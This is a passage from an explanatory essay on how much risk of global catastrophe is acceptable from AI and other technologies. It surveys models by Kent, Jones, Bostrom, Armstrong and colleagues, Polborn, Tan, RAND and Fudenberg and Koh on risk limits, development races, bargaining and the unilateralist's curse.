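Physicists have also made such mistakes about bombs. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

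Ord and colleagues applied their formula to CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared might create a black hole. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified such a low number. But they praised the safety analysis for using several layers of argument. It gave reasons to think that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate would keep an electric charge, and that any that were both stable and neutral would grow too slowly to matter, because otherwise similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

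Meeting Kent's limit of one in 10^15 would be much harder. If a safety argument has a 1/1000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion. The limit need not rule out ordinary activities. Ord and colleagues note that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. But if someone has described a way in which an experiment might destroy the world, no single argument is likely to show that the experiment meets Kent's limit.

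### Accepting risk for wealth and longer life

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gets limits many orders of magnitude higher. He imagines a planner who wants the best outcome for everyone and can use an AI system that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He says these risk figures are "completely made up" and uses them to show what the decision depends on.

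A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing it is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gained from growth, so the planner uses the AI. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner stops using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

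How soon this happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the coefficient is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and there is a one in three chance that everyone dies. If it is 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. But if the AI carries a 2% annual risk, the expected loss is 12% of a year's consumption from the start, so the planner never turns it on.

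Jones also considers a risk the world takes only once, when it adopts the AI. The table shows the largest risk the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and life expectancy doubled to 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When the coefficient is above 1, wealth can improve a year of life only up to a limit, so at a coefficient of 2 or 3 even unlimited consumption justifies little extra risk. The benefit of longer life is not limited in this way, and it directly offsets the chance of dying early. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the planner accepts a risk of more than 90%, because every later generation would live longer too.

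People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about whether to go ahead. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. A planner with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 would narrowly reject a 5% risk in return for faster growth alone, but would easily accept it if AI also doubled life expectancy.

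A risk that people accept can still be worth reducing. In the same paper, Jones notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

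### Bostrom's case for a 97% risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. Everyone alive will die within decades anyway, so he thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. Launching with a risk x of failure increases life expectancy if

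(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the same calculation gives a limit of 33%.

Bostrom then allows for delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer. People with 40 years left have about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and those who die before the launch miss its benefits. His equations imply that it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to a level that depends on how fast safety improves. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the launch should come when the risk is about 19%, which would take a little over nine years starting from 50%. If the work removes only 1% a year, the launch should come at 69%, because waiting reduces the risk so slowly. If it removes half each year, the launch should wait until the risk is about 3%.

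He adds many refinements, such as discounting the future and valuing additional years less as lives get longer, and often finds that the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He warns that his results do not by themselves support any policy.

These are limits for the whole world, not for each developer. If ten developers each launched a system with an independent 19% risk, the combined risk would be 88%, unless the first success stopped the other developers from launching. To keep the total at 19%, each developer could take a risk of only about 2%.

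A selfish actor might use Bostrom's reasoning even if humanity as a whole should not. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks. Better safety techniques could then make things worse. For example, if a selfish actor accepts risks of up to 97%, a technique that reduces its system's risk from 99% to 90% would lead it to launch a system it would otherwise have kept switched off.

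### The objections to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and counts people's well-being while ignoring most of their other preferences. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar points. They argued that many living people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, so human extinction would take away something they care about, however long they lived themselves. Bostrom replied that he does not claim his perspective is the correct one, only that it may be part of a more plausible view, and that governments spend much less on future generations than on people alive today. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct.

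The critic is right that the difference matters. Suppose humanity is certain to have Kent's 10^17 future lives of a century each unless a launch fails. If each future year of life counts for a hundred-thousandth as much as a year for someone alive now, Bostrom's limit falls from 97% to about 10%. If it counts for a thousandth as much, the limit is about 0.1%. This assumes that superintelligence would not lengthen those future lives. If it would, the limit could be much higher, as in Jones's calculation.

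Treating extinction as just a large number of individual deaths also causes a problem. A footnote in Bostrom's paper lets the probability of doom represent the expected share of the population that dies. His simplest model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies as to the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. Few people would approve of killing almost everyone so that the rest could live longer, and a 97% chance of extinction is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no one to carry on. Jones's planner also treats extinction this way, and Jones says that correcting this could lead to stricter limits.

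Other commenters pointed out that a failed superintelligence could leave people in a condition worse than death, and that biotechnology might extend lives without the risk. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far.

### Why the limits differ so much

The table converts the main limits into expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today.

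| Limit | Acceptable risk | Expected deaths | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, counting future lives | 1 in 10^22 per year | less than a trillionth per year | 10^17 future lives count equally |
| Kent, present lives only | 1 in 10^15 per year | 0.000008 per year | everyone deserves the protection given to people near a nuclear waste site |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion per year | 8 per year | natural risks set the standard |
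| Compton | 3 in a million, once | 24,000 | the bomb is needed in a world war |
| Jones, faster growth only | 4.9%, once | 390 million | wealth reaches everyone but has a limited value |
| Jones, growth and longer life | 29%, once | 2.3 billion | everyone's life expectancy doubles |
| Bostrom, launch now or never | 97%, once | 7.8 billion | survivors live for 1,400 years and future people don't count |

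Like the break-even risk, the acceptable risk depends a lot on how widely the gains are shared, which explains much of the gap between Kent and Jones. If twice as many people were at risk, Kent's limit would be half as high. Population size makes no difference in Jones's model, because each additional person has a life to lose but also shares in the gains.

### What would the public accept?

There seems to be no good survey of how large a risk of extinction people would accept in return for a stated benefit. Surveys about AI tend to ask instead how likely people think a catastrophe is. Haggstrom guesses that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and that most people would find the question bizarre. Kent's view that most people would tolerate fewer than ten or so deaths from a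 collider is also a guess. The only historical evidence is Kent's observation that Compton's risk figure of three in a million caused no controversy when Buck's article appeared in 1959, and it is weak because readers may have been reassured that the test was long over.

Haggstrom thinks that developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. A majority could still impose the risk on billions of people who had voted against it, possibly for good reasons. As Bostrom points out, people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, who can wait for a safer one.

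## Why does competition push cautious actors into large risks?

An actor with a strict limit on risk may still exceed it in a race. In the simple gamble, an actor who declines gives up only the gain. In a race, holding back also makes a rival more likely to win, which the actor may consider nearly as bad as ruin. Race models describe such situations as games in which less caution raises both an actor's chance of winning a prize and the chance of ruin for everyone.

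### Cutting safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes ruin with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because nobody uses their AI.

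A team values its own safe win at 1, disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. An enmity of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, μ is also 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no risk of ruin. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its AI would then have a 10% chance of causing ruin if it won, so its chance of a safe win is about 54%, which is still better than 50%. The other team has the same incentive, and each may keep making small cuts in response to the other's. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the probability of ruin is 50% and each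 team's chance of a safe win is 25%, down from 50% when both were completely safe.

The general result comes from weighing a small cut ε in safety. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the risk of ruin if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n with n teams. The two effects balance when

s = μ / (en)

and the probability of ruin is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. A high μ makes races safer, because skill then matters more than anything a team can gain by skimping. Lower enmity also makes them safer.

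Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When capabilities are public, the leading team needs to move only fast enough to discourage the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level Δ below the leader's. This stops being worthwhile once the leader has lowered its own safety to Δ/e, so the smaller its lead, the less safety the leader chooses. The table gives the probability of ruin from their formulas.

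| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Even two cautious teams, which consider losing only a tenth as bad as ruin, face an almost 10% probability of ruin when μ is 1 and all capabilities are public.

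The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* states that danger increases the more teams know about their own and one another's capabilities. The table only partly supports this. Complete ignorance is always safest, but when enmity is 0.5, two teams that know everything are safer than two that each know only their own capability. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes large risks because it can't win otherwise. If it also knows that its rival is far ahead, it has nothing to gain by taking them.

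Armstrong and colleagues thought that actors in 2013 were close to ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Assuming such ignorance is less natural now that companies release models their rivals can test, although a company's internal models may be further ahead.

### The most reckless player sets the level

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies a race in which every player deploys its own version of a technology. Each player chooses a level x, which measures how loosely its version is restricted. Looser versions are more powerful, but if any player reaches an unknown critical level, everyone dies. The probability of ruin, F, therefore depends only on the loosest level anyone chooses.

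If the world survives, the players compete for a prize. A player's chance of winning is its own x^a divided by the sum of everyone's x^a. The exponent a, called the sensitivity of the contest, determines how much a stronger technology helps. A player who is 10% looser than its only rival wins 57% of the time if a is 3 and 95% of the time if a is 30.

Ruin costs each player 1, losing the contest costs nothing, and winning is worth v. A player's expected payoff is

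(1 − F) × (chance of winning) × v − F

If v is 0.1, ruin is ten times as bad as winning is good. Such a player would accept a risk of ruin of up to 9.1% for a guaranteed prize, or up to 4.8% for an even chance of winning it.

In any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, they all choose the same level. A player who is stricter than someone else can loosen its restrictions to match. This improves its chance of winning and adds no risk, because the looser player has already determined F. The same is true even if the stricter player cares much less about the prize.

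Once the players are level, going further does add risk. The player who values the prize most has the most to gain from doing so, so if that player is content to stay, everyone else is too. That player therefore determines which levels can be equilibria. In the example below, with a sensitivity of 3, two cautious players who each value the prize at 0.01 would settle on a 0.7% risk of ruin. If one of them instead faces a rival who values the prize at 0.1, the cautious player accepts a 6.7% risk.

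It is also always an equilibrium for every player to drop all restrictions. If the others have done so, a player who keeps some lowers its chance of winning without protecting anyone, including itself. There may be safer equilibria, and Polborn follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in treating the safest as the one players would naturally settle on. If players choose in turn and see the earlier choices, only the safest equilibrium remains. The figures below assume that equilibrium, so they are optimistic.

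In Polborn's numerical example, the probability of ruin rises in proportion to x. The risk in the safest equilibrium for N players is then

1 / [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + v/N)/(av)]

With two players, a prize worth 0.1 and a sensitivity of 3, the bracket is 1 + 4 × 1.05/0.3 = 15, so the risk is 1/15, or 6.7%. With a sensitivity of 30, the bracket is 2.4 and the risk is about 42%. Even 6.7% is more than the 4.8% that each player would accept for an even chance of winning. At 42%, each player's expected payoff is −0.39, compared with about +0.05 if both had held back almost completely.

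The risk given by the formula does not depend on how dangerous the technology is. If the same level of x becomes twice as risky, the players halve x and end up at the same risk as before. The risk does depend on how much they fear ruin, and if ruin is a hundred times as bad as winning is good, the two risks fall to 0.7% and 6.9%. But if the prize has any value, a high enough sensitivity makes maximal recklessness the only equilibrium.

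Some of this depends on players paying nothing to be more reckless. Polborn notes that if x is a costly investment instead, players who care much less about winning may choose a lower level than the others, and a high enough cost can keep players from escalating to maximal recklessness. The model might also apply to criminal gangs, which often fail to limit their violence even though too much of it would bring a government crackdown on them all.

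### Are more rivals worse?

The formula understates the risk for ten players, giving 2.6% and 21%, far lower than for two. It is too low because it checks only that no player wants to loosen its restrictions very slightly, and a player may still want to loosen them by more. At a sensitivity of 30 and a risk of 21%, a player who became 5% looser would add about one percentage point to the risk of ruin, but its chance of winning if the world survived would rise from 10% to 32%. With a prize worth 0.1, the better chance of winning outweighs the added risk. Polborn's full equilibrium condition, which covers changes of every size, gives higher risks for ten players and the same risks for two.

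| Players | Sensitivity | Risk of ruin from the formula | Risk of ruin from the full condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 30 | 42% | 42% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 30 | 21% | 34% |

Two rivals are still worse than ten, but at the higher sensitivity the difference is modest.

Beyond the first rival, each added rival leads players to take less risk, because loosening safety improves a player's chance of winning by less. With a sensitivity of 3, loosening by 1% raises that chance by about 0.75 percentage points against one rival and by 0.27 against nine. The harm a player suffers from ruin hardly changes with the number of others who die too. With pollution, each polluter suffers a smaller share of the harm as the number of people grows, so more polluters usually means more pollution per head. A lone developer in Polborn's model has nobody to beat and chooses a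 safer level than competitors would.

Armstrong and colleagues mostly find the opposite, as their table shows, because they make different assumptions about who can cause ruin. In their race, a team's lack of precautions is dangerous only if the team wins. With five teams, each team will probably lose, so its own recklessness is less likely to cause disaster, but cutting safety raises its chance of winning by as much as it does with fewer teams. In Polborn's race, a reckless player endangers itself whether it wins or loses.

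*Racing to the Precipice* also describes an exception. More teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of capability, at 5, the risk of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

Polborn's result also depends on all the players sharing one critical level. Their risks have a common cause, like those of the laboratories that all run the same experiment, so ten players at a given level are no more dangerous than one. If ten players each ran an independent 3.4% risk, the combined risk would be 29%. The risks from real AI systems are probably partly shared and partly independent, since companies use similar methods but make their own mistakes. Competition might also draw money away from safety.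 In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. It would be unwise to encourage more competitors based on Polborn's model alone.

### Deploying at an expected loss

In the models discussed so far, a greater fear of ruin makes players more careful, even if not careful enough. Tan argues, however, that in a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can, the size of the disaster does not affect when the players deploy.

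Two players can each deploy at a cost I. Deployment goes well with probability q and produces an AGI worth V. The player who deploys is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share k of the value. With probability 1 − q, deployment goes wrong and each player loses D. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − k)qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: kqV − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out, and leading is better if V is above

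I / [(1 − 2k)q]

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. It doesn't depend on D, the loss from ruin, so a player who would lose ten times as much still deploys at the same point.

A player who asks instead whether deployment is worthwhile in itself compares leading with zero. Leading has a positive expected value only if V is above the survival threshold:

[I + (1 − q)D] / [(1 − k)q]

Suppose the follower gets nothing, the probability of success is 0.5, deployment costs 1 and D is 100. The preemption threshold is 1/0.5, or 2, and the survival threshold is 51/0.5, or 102. If the AGI is worth between 2 and 102, Tan's players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. He calls this range the suicide region. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the AGI was worth 202.

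The width of the region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. (Tan's paper subtracts them the other way round, which gives a negative width.) When the follower gets nothing, the width is

(1 − q)D / q

which is 100 in this example. If D rises to 1,000, the players still deploy from 2, but deployment is worthwhile only above 1,002. A larger disaster widens the region because it raises the value that would justify deployment and leaves the players' behaviour unchanged. Better safety narrows it. If success has a probability of 0.9 and D is 100, the region runs only from about 1.1 to 12.2.

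The cancellation occurs only if both players bear the loss. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race for AI supremacy in which a developer who skips safety steps risks a setback that wipes out only its own winnings. If ruin in Tan's example likewise fell only on the player who caused it, the follower would lose nothing, and no one would deploy below 102.

Tan draws a contrast with nuclear deterrence. He supposes that a state could launch a first strike with probability q of destroying its enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate. If the strike fails, the attacker loses D to retaliation. If the state waits, the enemy waits too and both survive, so waiting is worth about zero. The prize needed to justify a strike is then (I + (1 − q)D)/q, which rises with D, so more destructive weapons make both sides more reluctant to attack. With the same numbers as before, the prize needed is 102.

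But nuclear ruin is also shared. The two cases have different outcomes because Tan assumes that a nuclear rival waits if you wait, while an AGI rival deploys if you wait. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives an example of mutual deterrence in which the enemy may either refrain or strike. If the enemy refrains, striking is worth −2 and refraining 0. If the enemy strikes, striking is worth −4 and refraining −5. Each side therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt that the other will stay.

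### Would the rival deploy anyway?

Tan's AGI race looks much the same when the rival can also wait. Suppose the AGI is worth 50, in the middle of the suicide region. The table shows one player's expected payoff. If both players try to deploy, a coin toss decides who leads.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Player waits | 0 | −50 |
| Player deploys | −26 | −38 |

Each player does better by matching the rival's choice, and the advantage is large when the rival waits. Both players waiting is therefore an equilibrium throughout the suicide region, and it is the best equilibrium for both. D cancels only in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, a larger D makes deployment less attractive, as it does with nuclear weapons.

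Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model applies to a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. A good argument supports this if the value of AGI is certain to keep rising. Above 102, each player will deploy whatever the other does. So at 101, a player can deploy at once for an expected loss of 0.5, or wait until 102 and face an even chance of 0 or −50. Deploying at once is better, and because both players know this, each would rather deploy at 100, and so on down to 2, where leading is no better than following. Restraint unravels from the end, as it does in many economic models of preemption. To prevent this, the players need a reason to believe that deployment won't become profitable, or some assurance about what each will do when it does.

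Tan also assumes that the rival would deploy at the same risk. This is doubtful even if the rival is certain to deploy, because in the same paper the probability of success rises with the time spent on safety research. Under Tan's formula, if a certain amount of research has brought the risk down to 50%, the same amount again will bring it down to 25%. Suppose the player can deploy now at 50% risk, and the rival would do the extra research and deploy later at 25%. When the AGI is worth 50, deploying now is worth −26 to the player and letting the rival win is worth −25, so the player does slightly better to lose the race. If D is 1,000, the figures are −476 and −250, and losing is much better. The size of the disaster therefore affects the choice again once waiting changes the risk. A difference in risk can also favor deploying sooner, since a player who believes its own system is safer than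 its rival's has an extra reason to hurry.

Actors can be wrong about a rival's intentions. The American atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany. In a memoir that Polborn quotes, the Nazi armaments minister Albert Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain whether a nuclear reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect of turning the Earth into a glowing star. By Speer's account, this contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb, but the Americans continued their project.

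Heads of AI companies have stated preferences that fit the table better than they fit Tan's assumption. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses these remarks to introduce a model of the problem. Public remarks are easy to make, and a company that intended to race regardless might say the same. But if the remarks are sincere, each company's acceleration depends partly on what it expects the others to do.

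Tan expects that a warning shot, meaning a disaster that people survive and that might frighten them into cooperating, would not slow the race on its own, because it would only raise the players' estimate of D. This prediction relies on the same assumption, that the rival is certain to deploy at the same risk. If the rival is undecided, a frightening accident could persuade both sides that deployment isn't worth it.

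### When a larger shared loss makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls below one half, to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

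If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x and costs it c. It therefore pays to accelerate if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The left-hand side is then 20. The table gives a country's expected payoff when the shared cost is below 20 and when it is above 20.

| | Shared cost 10 | Shared cost 30 |
|---|---|---|
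| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Country accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |

With a shared loss of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 each instead of the 60 they would get from mutual restraint. With a shared loss of 30, a country does best to keep to the baseline if it expects its rival to do the same. A large enough shared loss therefore makes mutual restraint stable, which Tan's model rules out.

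In both models, a country whose rival accelerates bears c whatever it does, so c cancels and accelerating is worth 20 more than holding back, however large the disaster. Both countries accelerating is therefore always an equilibrium, like maximal recklessness in Polborn's model. A larger loss can make restraint possible, but it can't end a race if neither country believes the other will slow down.

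Restraint can be the only equilibrium if a second country's rush adds danger of its own, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the limits of their model. With a shared cost of 30, the second rush would have to add more than 20 to each country's cost for restraint to be the only equilibrium. So the race is hardest to stop when one reckless actor can create nearly all the risk alone.

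Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose the shared cost is 10, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. In each round without AGI, a country earns 5 if both keep to the baseline, 4 if both accelerate and 6 if it accelerates alone. If both always keep to the baseline, each gets a total of 105. A country that accelerates first would get 124 if its rival never reacted, but only about 90 if the rival accelerated for good from the next round. Both countries therefore keep to the baseline if each would respond to acceleration in this way.

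The threat becomes less effective as AGI gets closer. With these numbers, if the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is above 50%, a country again does better by cheating, because there probably won't be another round in which to punish it. The threat also works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

Other models of states reach conflicting conclusions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) looks for the costs at which a moratorium on superintelligence would be in states' own interest. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. A moratorium that is stable when states can only pause or race may not be stable when they can also sabotage each other.

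### Slowing down during the race

A model with a single choice between waiting and deploying doesn't let an actor slow down and watch how a rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each advance until they decide to stop for good, and each sees at once if the other stops. The risk comes from developing the technology further, so it ends when both have stopped. In one example, the firms compete for shares of a growing prize while the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, rises over time. If the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time, neither firm continues for more than about 3.5 units. If it starts at 0.4, the limit is about 1.7 units, and if it starts at 0.8, both firms stop immediately. A higher starting hazard ends the race sooner, contrary to what Tan's model would suggest.

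This works because a firm that stops knows its rival will see it and will then want to stop as well. If the rival learns of it too slowly, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Information helps here because firms learn whether a rival is holding back and can reward restraint. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams instead learn how close the race is, and knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing nothing.

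In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also allow firms to slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the most capable firm is ahead of safety research. Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10% a year. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the hazard is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety. Their results then depend on the hazard as follows.

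| Hazard while ahead of safety | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing at full speed, but not keeping pace with safety for good |
| 5% to 10% a year | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above 10% a year | Keeping pace with safety, but not racing at full speed in all circumstances |

When the hazard is above 10%, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Only the most advanced system creates risk, so the world is safer until the rival catches up. Tan's players can't gain this way, because one player's waiting doesn't reduce the danger. But even at high hazards, the firms may not slow down if their systems are already far ahead of safety, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued exposure to disaster.

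Slow detection also weakens restraint in this model. Firms may develop systems internally long before they release them, and a rival that finds out late has already lost ground. In the same example, with profits discounted at 15% a year and a hazard of 6%, firms hold back only if each learns what the other has built within about two years. At 8%, detection can take up to about eight years. Below 5%, even very prompt detection is not enough, because both firms would rather race than keep pace with safety.

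## Why do different values and beliefs make agreement hard?

Two actors can disagree about the same project because they have different values or different beliefs. One may consider ruin much worse, compared with the gain, and so have a lower break-even risk. Or they may have the same break-even risk but disagree about how likely ruin is. More evidence can, at least in principle, settle a disagreement about likelihood, but not one about how much future generations matter. Payments can sometimes help actors with different values reach an agreement, but they don't make anyone's estimate of the risk more accurate.

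### Bargaining over a joint limit

Suppose two countries, each with 100 million people, negotiate a joint limit on the total risk of ruin from a new technology. They agree about how dangerous the technology is. A looser limit lets both develop it faster, but each country's gain grows with the square root of the permitted risk, so each further loosening adds less. The bold country counts only its living citizens and, at $10 million per life, values its loss from ruin at $1,000 trillion. The cautious country also counts future generations and values its loss at ten times as much. The table gives the results of this invented example in trillions of dollars. Net value is a country's gain minus its expected loss from ruin.

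| Joint limit | Gain to each country | Net value to the bold country | Net value to the cautious country | Total net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 1 in 400 | 10 | 7.5 | −15 | −7.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 10 | −80 | −70 |

The cautious country wants a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the bold country wants 1 in 100. A tenfold difference in how bad they consider ruin leads to a hundredfold difference in their preferred limits.

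Whether payments help, and who pays, depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose first that the strict limit applies unless both countries agree to loosen it. Loosening it to 1 in 2,500 would cost the cautious country $1 trillion and be worth $1.7 trillion to the bold one. The bold country can therefore pay the cautious one any amount between those figures and leave both better off.

Now suppose the bold country can go ahead without an agreement. The most reckless player then sets the level of risk for everyone, as in Polborn's race, so both countries live with a 1% risk. Tightening the limit to 1 in 2,500 would cost the bold country $6.4 trillion and save the cautious one $80 trillion, so the bold country can demand payment for its restraint. The limit is the same as before, but the cautious country now pays the bold one instead of the reverse. If the two split the net benefit evenly,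 the bold country receives $43.2 trillion, more than twice what it would have gained from the technology at its favourite limit.

A payment like this would cost $432,000 for each citizen of the cautious country, and the future generations who benefit most from the limit can't contribute. The more a country fears ruin, the more its rival can charge, so the cautious country has a reason to hide its fear and the bold one to exaggerate its indifference. A third country with no interest in the technology might start a dangerous project just to be paid to stop. If the cautious country pays everything in advance, the bold one can take the money and carry on, so instalments would be safer.

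With more countries, a single holdout can block the agreement. Suppose one country is cautious and two are bold, and either bold country can bring back the 1% risk by itself. Compensating both would take only $12.8 trillion, and the cautious country would pay up to $80 trillion. But if one bold country agrees to sign for $20 trillion, on condition that everyone signs, the other can demand up to $60 trillion, because the agreement is worthless without it. Each bold country would therefore rather sign last. If both hold out for $60 trillion, they demand more than the cautious country will pay, and no agreement is reached. Going ahead without a holdout doesn't help much, since the holdout would still run the 1% risk.

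### The unilateralist's curse

Greed is not the only obstacle, since the unilateralist's curse affects even actors who want only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model it by supposing that each actor estimates a project's value as its true value, V, plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. With N actors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

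1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x.

Suppose the project is worth −1, so nobody should undertake it, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor has about a 16% chance of going ahead, because its error must be above +1. The chance that at least one actor proceeds is 58% with five actors and 82% with ten. Nobody in this model is biased, and the average of the estimates becomes more accurate as the group grows. But whether the project goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, which becomes less accurate as more actors are added.

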